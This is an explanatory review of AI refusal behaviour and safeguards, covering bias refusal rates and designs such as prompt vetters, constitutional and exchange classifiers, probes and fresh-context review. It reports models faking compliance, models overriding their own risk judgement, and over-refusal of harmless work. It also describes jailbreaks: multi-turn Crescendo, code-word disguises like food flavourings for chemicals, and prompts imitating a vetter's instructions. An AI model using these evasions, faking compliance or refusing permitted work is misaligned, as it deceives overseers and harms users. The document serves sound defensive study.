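The filter didn't remove the scene, and they were able to copy and publish it. They mention no colour change for the more offensive later story, only the note ChatGPT wrote underneath. Vock doesn't mention a warning either. A classifier that labels text after the user has read it cannot explain why a request failed, though a stricter version of the same system could.

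OpenAI's moderation system, a tool for flagging harmful text, flagged insults to some groups far more often than insults to others. *I’m Afraid I Can’t Do That* (Reuter and Schulze, 2023) describes a test in which David Rozado combined group names with negative adjectives, such as "dishonest" or "greedy", and recorded which combinations the system flagged as hateful. It flagged more than 80% of those about the groups it protected most, including Black, gay and disabled people, but under 20% of those about Republicans and wealthy people.

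If ChatGPT's filter worked the same way, a racist critique would be much more likely to trigger it than a critique insulting the rich. The summary doesn't give the rate for women, so it doesn't show whether the filter would also flag racism more often than sexism. Testers can check whether a filter is responsible by looking for replies that start normally and then disappear or change colour, which wouldn't happen if the model itself refused.

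### Comparing subjects under controlled conditions

Several research teams have compared refusals across subjects, using far more requests than the journalists did. None tested critiques, but their results are still relevant because heavier training should make a model refuse more on racism whatever the method.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, tested ten models with 100 requests each for racial, gender and religious bias. They sent the requests plainly and then with three known jailbreak methods. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock refusal phrases, and separately had GPT-4 judge whether it was biased. They conclude that models are generally more susceptible to attacks on gender than on race or religion. The table shows results for five of the models on the plain requests.

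| Model | Race: not refused | Race: biased | Gender: not refused | Gender: biased | Religion: not refused | Religion: biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0% | 10% | 7% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 3% | 11% | 14% | 28% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 4% | 80% | 18% | 72% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41% | 6% | 73% | 24% | 65% | 17% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 90% | 55% | 98% | 58% | 92% | 63% |

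GPT-4's results on race depend on the measure. Without an attack, it refused requests about race least often, yet none of its replies to them counted as biased. With whichever of the three attacks scored highest on each measure, 77% of its replies about race contained no refusal phrase, but at most 3% were biased, compared with 14% for gender. For GPT-3.5 without an attack, more replies about gender were biased than were free of refusal phrases, so some must have contained both a refusal phrase and a biased statement.

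The judged figures are more reliable here, because matching stock phrases is a poor measure of refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a collection of requests for testing refusals, checked ways of scoring replies against human labels. Keyword matching scored 37.3 and a small model trained for the job scored 81.0, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

On the judged figures, the chat models in the table gave biased answers on gender more often than on race. Pythia, a plain text-continuing model without safety training, showed hardly any gap. This pattern would be expected if safety training had dealt with racism more thoroughly than with gender bias. Mistral 7B fits that explanation less well, because the version that Zhao and colleagues tested was also a plain model, yet 29% of its replies about race were biased, compared with 42% for gender. They suggest that gender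 bias may be more deeply ingrained in the training data, which would fit the Mistral result better.

The requests on different subjects may also have differed in severity. One of the team's gender examples asks only for a question that assumes some stereotype, while its race example asks for evidence to support an insult against a named ethnic group. A model could refuse the second request more firmly because it is more severe, rather than because it is about race.

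*SORRY-Bench* tested 56 models on 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. Models most often refused requests involving harassment, crimes against children and sexual crimes, fulfilling only 9% to 11% of them. They refused hate speech, which has five separate categories, less often. Two older Claude models refused almost everything in both the hate speech and the crime categories, so their results show no special resistance to racism.

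The wording of a request could matter more than its subject. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the plain requests, and five persuasive rewordings each raised that rate by 52 to 65 percentage points. Role play, which had worked well for Vock, raised it by only 5 points.

*C-ΔΘ* tested unaltered Gemma models on requests from the same collection. Gemma 3 4B refused 78.0% of hateful requests, compared with 54.5% of all requests. In a second group of topic sets, which the paper marks with a plus sign, it refused 65.0% on hate and 66.5% on crime, so it no longer refused hate more often than crime. The larger Gemma 2 9B refused 96.0% on hate and 93.9% on crime in the original sets. Differences this small are weak evidence about any one subject, particularly when a model refuses nearly everything.

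Gondil (2026) ran a slightly different test in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, in which models predicted whether they would refuse a request and then received the same request in a fresh context. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each with two paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 made predictions on hate speech that were 98.9% to 100% accurate, better than on weapons, the hardest topic overall. Hate speech was GPT-5.2's weakest topic, at 82.2%.

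Gondil attributes the Claude result to training that heavily emphasized hate speech, whereas weapons have many legitimate uses that make the boundary less clear. This is a guess, since Gondil could not see the training data. Predictability also doesn't imply refusal, because a model could correctly predict that it would answer every request. The test used a fresh context, so the result doesn't cover conversations in which the model has already said something. It does suggest that the boundary around hate speech is firmer in some companies' models than in others, so a failure on one assistant may not carry over to another.

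The only multi-turn results show no sign of special resistance. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran Crescendo, the gradual jailbreak described earlier, on ten harmful tasks, about 20 times each. For propaganda inciting violence against a group, it succeeded in 76.5% of runs on the standard Llama 3 model and 72.2% on the version with circuit breakers. The averages over all ten tasks were 64.2% and 54.2%. Only two tasks had higher success rates on both models. One concerned the exploitation of children, which *SORRY-Bench* found to be among the most refused subjects when users ask directly. So how often models refuse direct requests on a subject may be a poor predictor of how often multi-turn attacks succeed.

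The samples are also small. A rate of 76.5% matches 13 successes in 17 scored runs, which would mean the true rate could be anywhere between about 50% and 93%, a range that includes the average. Each subject had only one task, and the automated scoring was not fully reliable. The figures are good evidence that gradual requests can produce hateful text in these models, but not that hateful text is easier to obtain than other kinds.

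Results on stereotypes change again with the setting. *FairI Tales* (2025), which tested models on prejudices common in India, found particularly low refusal rates for religious stereotypes. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined, or if it chose both or neither of two identities when asked which fitted a description. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), models autocompleted questions about social groups, as a search engine does. Toxic completions were rare, but 75 concerned peoples and ethnicities and only 17 concerned gender. These are counts, not rates, and there may have been more questions about ethnic groups, so they don't reverse the result from Zhao's team, but they make it hard to claim that models handle racism better than sexism in general.

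### Compliance that isn't real

Comparisons between subjects also assume that a reply which looks harmful is harmful. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* casts doubt on this by showing that many models faked compliance when offered the option, for instance by writing a recipe around chemicals that don't exist. How often they did this varied unpredictably. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked compliance, while newer and larger Gemini models did so more than older and smaller ones. The researchers found no explanation in the type of training or the use of reasoning.

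More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, so the problem may grow. In open models, a simple classifier trained on internal representations of honest and dishonest statements could still detect the fakes. On mathematics problems, where wrong answers are easy to verify, the classifier separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones. The fake harmful replies resembled the deliberately wrong answers.

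Faking probably affects results more on some subjects than others. Only a chemist may be able to tell that a dangerous-looking recipe is useless, but any reader can see the harm in a racist essay. If automated judges count fake recipes as successes, they will overstate how often a method works on weapons or drugs, and racism will look resistant by comparison even if models are no less likely to comply. This is an inference, since the paper did not compare subjects this way.

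Fake compliance on racism would look more like Gaumond's first song, which had the form she asked for but the opposite message. GPT-4's plain replies in the Zhao study may include some fake compliance, because 35% of those about race contained no refusal phrase and none were biased. Reuter and Schulze found many replies that fell between compliance and refusal when they labelled ChatGPT's answers to 1,706 prompts by hand. They counted 646 as refusals, but only 346 of those were outright rejections. In 215 cases ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question, and in 61 it disputed an assumption in the prompt. In another 21, it gave a disclaimer and then answered anyway.

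Whether the method "failed" can depend on how a tester classifies those 21. *SORRY-Bench* counts a reply as fulfilling the request if any of its content directly does so, even if the reply includes disclaimers. In January 2023, ChatGPT wrote Gaumond a rap song under her original title that was arguably more sexist than the December version, then added a note discouraging the phrase in the title. That reply would count as a success for her under the *SORRY-Bench* rule, but might well count as a refusal under the labels that Reuter and Schulze used.

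## Safeguards that look beyond the latest message

The question "What is wrong with your summary?" is harmless in most conversations, but in a few it is a way around a refusal. A safeguard must read more than the question to tell these cases apart. A cinema that runs a chat assistant, for example, could check the customer's message, the assistant's draft answer, the whole conversation, or the reasoning the assistant writes before it replies.

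### Checking the request

In December 2022, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of Aligned AI proposed that a second language model should vet each prompt before ChatGPT received it. They used ChatGPT for the vetting too. They told it to act as a suspicious safety engineer, warned it that hackers had written some of the prompts, and asked it to answer yes or no to each prompt and then explain why. If it answered no, the user would see an error message.

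The vetter blocked a poem about burglary, a comic paragraph on tax fraud and a drug recipe presented as part of a story. It also blocked a request to imitate a computer terminal, partly because the user wanted to put remarks in curly brackets, which it classified as a hacker's technique. Armstrong and Gorman were pleased with that decision, but somebody learning to use a terminal might send the same request.

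They had not tested the idea thoroughly, and they estimated a 95% chance that someone would break it within a week. Readers did so in the comments under the post. Their prompts imitated the vetter's own instructions and verdict, so that it treated the user's text as its own. Gorman pointed out that some of the prompts that got through produced nothing dangerous when given to ChatGPT. Another commenter, Beth Barnes, argued that OpenAI could have made its existing filter just as strict by adjusting a threshold.

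A better vetter might resist those tricks, but self-referential framing can work without them. If the vetter reads only the latest message $u_n$, its verdict is a function $v(u_n)$, so the same words get the same verdict in every conversation. It must either pass every request to criticise a summary or block them all, including one from a customer who noticed that the lead actor was missing.

Showing the vetter the earlier turns would help, but it would then have more to read. It would also still have to decide before the assistant answers, even though the same request can lead to a remark about a missing actor or to a verdict on the film.

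### Checking the draft answer

An output classifier avoids that problem because it reads what the assistant has written. Anthropic's version starts from a "constitution", here a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A model uses the rules to write training examples for the classifiers. In the first generation, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the output as the assistant produced it.

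According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews these systems, Anthropic tested the first generation on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. Their success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes as not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

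The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated how much compute the classifiers use by counting the tokens each one reads and writes. For a prompt of $N$ tokens and an answer of $M$, the input classifier reads $N$ tokens and writes one, while the output classifier reads $M$ and writes none, because it produces a score instead of text. A classifier that reasons in words before deciding uses more compute because it writes many more tokens.

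In the first generation of classifiers, the one that checked the model's answers read nothing else, which is a weakness when the answer is a critique. A customer could ask the cinema's assistant to call the film "the soup" and say how it tastes. If the assistant replied "lukewarm and far too long in the pot", the classifier would treat this as a restaurant review. Red-teamers (people hired or invited to test a system by attacking it) used the same method against Anthropic's classifiers, with food flavourings standing in for chemicals. They also got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through a long piece of code and having the model reassemble it.

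Such disguises make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them, since an attacker could look for a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

A critique can have a similar effect without any code words. "Your second sentence has it the wrong way round" conveys an opinion of the film to anyone who can see the second sentence, but a classifier that checks only the output can't detect that opinion. A revision is easier to catch because the new text usually makes sense by itself.

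### Reading the answer with the conversation

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier". It assesses the prompt first, then reads the answer in batches as the model produces it, in the context of the conversation. That context allows it to identify what "soup" refers to, or which sentence was the wrong way round.

Red-teamers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older pair of classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. With counts this small, the exchange classifier would have had two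 or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time even if both systems had been equally hard to break.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one for the final decision. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the representations Claude has already computed while writing. At each token $t$, the probe calculates

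$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where $\psi_t$ is the representation at that point, taken from all the layers together, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. A higher $z_t$ means the text looks more harmful. Training averages the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one alarming word does not condemn a whole answer. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, still on the harmless side of zero.

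When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

For example, if the probe's score were 2 and the classifier's were −3, the result would be −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh a mild warning from the probe. The table compares the four systems.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
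|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system in the last row improves mainly by needing less extra computing, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1%. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original system, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Measured against the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two systems in between refused less than the final one.

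The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that the system flagged while running in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and some of those flags may have been correct. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the system finally flagged only about one in 110 escalated exchanges. The second check is needed because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did.

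Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. None of them found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found such strategies for the version with two classifiers and no probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

For self-referential prompting, the probe may share a weakness with the model it monitors. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Llama 3's representations of the same answer looked less harmful when more of the conversation came before it, and a probe uses representations of that kind. The separate classifier should help, because a probe and an external classifier share fewer errors than two external classifiers do. The published tests do not isolate gradual conversations, so the size of the problem is unknown.

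All of these results also concern weapons. A classifier applies only the rules it was trained on, so one trained on weapons would let through a racist essay or a film review. The cinema would need its own rules, examples and tests.

OpenAI also uses lightweight checks to decide where to run more demanding ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns biology before a slower one checks it for harm. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks a policy, also relies on smaller classifiers to choose what it reads. According to *Exstill*, the Safety Reasoner sometimes runs separately from the conversation to avoid delaying the reply. A check that finishes after the customer has read the critique can only affect what happens next.

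When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users' requests involve tools, and acknowledged that this takes significant computing power. The monitoring targets what the model does with its tools, so it might not detect an opinion in a critique.

### Training on whole conversations

Developers can also try to train the assistant itself to handle follow-ups better. The training formula given earlier made a good reply $y$ more probable after a request $x$, and $x$ can be a whole conversation. For example, a customer might ask for a rating, receive a neutral summary and ask for a less bland version. A good $y$ would then liven up the prose but still give no verdict.

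The training set would also need conversations that end with the same message but where nothing is being withheld, paired with ordinary answers. Otherwise the model could learn to treat the words "less bland" as a sign of a harmful request. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that closely matched examples like these prevent more over-refusal than general ones, though the model may also miss more harmful requests.

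This safeguard adds almost no computation to each reply, because developers do the work before release. But its coverage is limited by the conversations they think to include. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn, and Salmani and Lewis found that safe first replies poorly predicted whether later ones would be safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model on 22 September, reports uneven progress since Claude Opus 5. In multi-turn tests, the newer model did better on biological weapons, worse on influence operations and on surveillance and tracking people, and about the same on child safety and mental health. With single messages, it gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

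Reporting one average for all multi-turn tests could hide such changes. The biological weapons result also shows that single-turn and multi-turn safety can move in opposite directions in the same model, at least on different subjects. These tests measure whole conversations and do not single out requests for critique or revision, so they do not show whether the decline on influence operations involves the model's own earlier text.

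### Correcting the model's reasoning

Developers can also intervene in the reasoning that some models do before they answer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules. OpenAI first gives the model a request along with the relevant rules and has it reason about how they apply. A grader selects the good examples, and OpenAI trains the model on their reasoning and answers with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself. In a second stage, a grader with access to the rules rewards answers that follow them.

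Like training on rationales, this might carry over to indirect requests better than training on stock refusals does. The drawback is the extra text that the model writes before each reply.

GPT-5's safe-completion training, covered earlier, rewards the finished answer instead of the reasoning. A critique that faults the summary's length and omissions without judging the film could therefore receive a higher reward than a polite refusal.

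Reasoning can also lead a model to break its rules, as in the self-jailbreaking described earlier. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, sent 2,000 test requests to several open reasoning models. One judge model checked whether the reasoning had identified the risk, and another checked whether the answer was safe. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, the model had identified the risk and then overridden that judgement. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

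Yong and Bach found an excuse in only 20% to 60% of unsafe answers. Different definitions may explain much of the difference. In 57% to 59% of the cases that Mao and colleagues classified, the model decided that a warning would make the answer acceptable. In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent, which is closer to what Yong and Bach counted. About 39% of 80% is 31% of unsafe answers, well within Yong and Bach's range.

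Habitually adding a warning is a particular problem when the assistant revises a summary, because it could keep its disclaimer and turn the rest into a review.

Mao and colleagues divided the reasoning into three parts: noticing the risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. They tried two repairs, both built from 15,000 harmful requests. In the first, Safety Recomposition, the model keeps the part that noticed the risk but rewrites the analysis and the decision. It then trains on the corrected reasoning and a safe answer.

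The second, Safety Backtrack, leaves the faulty reasoning in place and adds a passage in which the model checks and corrects it. Training on all of this text would also teach the model the faulty reasoning, so the researchers kept that part as context and applied the training formula given earlier only to the tokens of the self-check and the final answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B and includes SafeKey, an earlier method. PAIR is a jailbreak in which another model keeps rewording a request.

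| Version | Attack success, average of five tests (0–100) | Attack success, PAIR | Reasoning, average of four tests (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.8 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| SafeKey | 9.6 | 10.4 | 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9 | 23.2 | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1 | 17.1 | 84.9 |

Unlike SafeKey, both repairs kept most of the model's ability in mathematics, science and programming. But SafeKey gave better protection against PAIR, the most successful attack on the original model, and it had the best safety average on the smallest model tested. Scores in mathematics and code do not measure whether a repaired model has become more reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects.

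Safety Backtrack has the model look for mistakes in what it has just written. It did worse than rewriting the reasoning on the 32-billion-parameter model and, by less than a point, on the 14-billion one, while the two methods tied on the smallest model. Models tend to be lenient towards their own work, which may explain the gap, but the researchers did not test this.

### Reviewing the answer in a fresh context

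The assistant could check its draft answer before sending it, preferably in a fresh context. The same model can do this check. If the system instead adds the question "does your answer break the rules?" to the conversation, the draft is in the assistant's own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their work most leniently.

Removing the whole exchange would bring back the soup problem, because some answers make no sense without it. Khullar and colleagues suggest putting both the transcript and the action to be judged into the new context. The reviewer can then see what the second sentence said, but it reads the conversation as a document, and the draft does not appear as its own last message. This may make the review of a critique stricter, but that is an inference, since the researchers did not test critiques of earlier answers.

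Developers have a financial reason not to run the review in a new context, which can't reuse the computations the model has stored for the conversation, as a follow-up question can. Suppose each exchange adds 300 tokens and the system reviews all ten replies in a conversation. If every review starts from scratch, the reviewer processes 300 tokens, then 600, and so on up to 3,000, for a total of 16,500. A reviewer that stores its own computations between turns would need to process only about 3,000.

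A developer may also overestimate how well the cheaper check works. Tests of a reviewer often use a fixed collection of texts written by other models or people, and the leniency can disappear on those texts. Khullar and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen from such tests may let through more bad work in use than the developer planned for. The tests should use drafts the assistant has just written.

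A fresh context also cannot give the model knowledge it lacks. If the assistant does not recognise a phrase as an insult, another copy of it probably won't either, wherever the phrase appears.

### What over-refusal costs

Suppose a student asks the assistant for an essay on whether to lower the voting age to 16, and then asks what is wrong with it. The assistant could usefully point out that the essay gives no evidence for its claim that turnout would rise, treats all 16-year-olds alike, and spends four paragraphs on the case for and one on the case against, all of which the student can fix. But an assistant that has learned to be wary of political opinions and of requests to criticise its own work might reply that it cannot take sides.

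The student gets no criticism and still has a lopsided essay, which may now look better than it is. The reason for refusing is also wrong, since finding a weak argument does not mean opposing the policy. If the student rephrases the question until the assistant complies, an automatic monitor may classify a reasonable complaint as repeated attempts to get around the refusal.

Even an accurate safeguard can refuse more students than attackers, because there are so many more students. Let $q$ be the share of such requests that seek withheld content, $d$ the share of those that the safeguard catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. The proportion of its refusals that are justified is

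$$\frac{qd}{qd + (1-q)f}.$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests for criticism, 10 seek withheld content, and a safeguard catches nine of them. If it also refuses 1% of the harmless requests, it makes about 100 mistaken refusals, and only 8% of all its refusals are justified. If it refuses 0.05% of the harmless requests, it makes about five mistaken refusals, and 64% are justified. This is why developers work so hard to reduce error rates that already look tiny.

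Models from the same company can differ widely in how often they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards, a task in which refusing to examine a toxin counts as a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not decline any sequences.

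Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests in its standard tests and was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor. In computer security tests run without the extra safeguards used in production, the model helped with harmless and dual-use work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

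Anthropic has accepted more false alarms with its most capable models. At the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% reported for the earlier classifiers, because that was a share of queries rather than sessions and because Fable's safeguards also cover cybersecurity. A safeguard that independently blocked 0.05% of messages would affect about 1% of 20-message sessions.

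According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but its classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline uses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Fewer blocks could mean fewer mistakes or weaker protection, and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before.

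Anthropic also makes false alarms less disruptive. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request in one of these areas, an older Claude model answers instead. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields. A fallback works when the danger comes from abilities that only the newest model has. It would let the student get the essay criticised after a false alarm, but it would not help the cinema, because an older model can give an opinion of a film just as easily.
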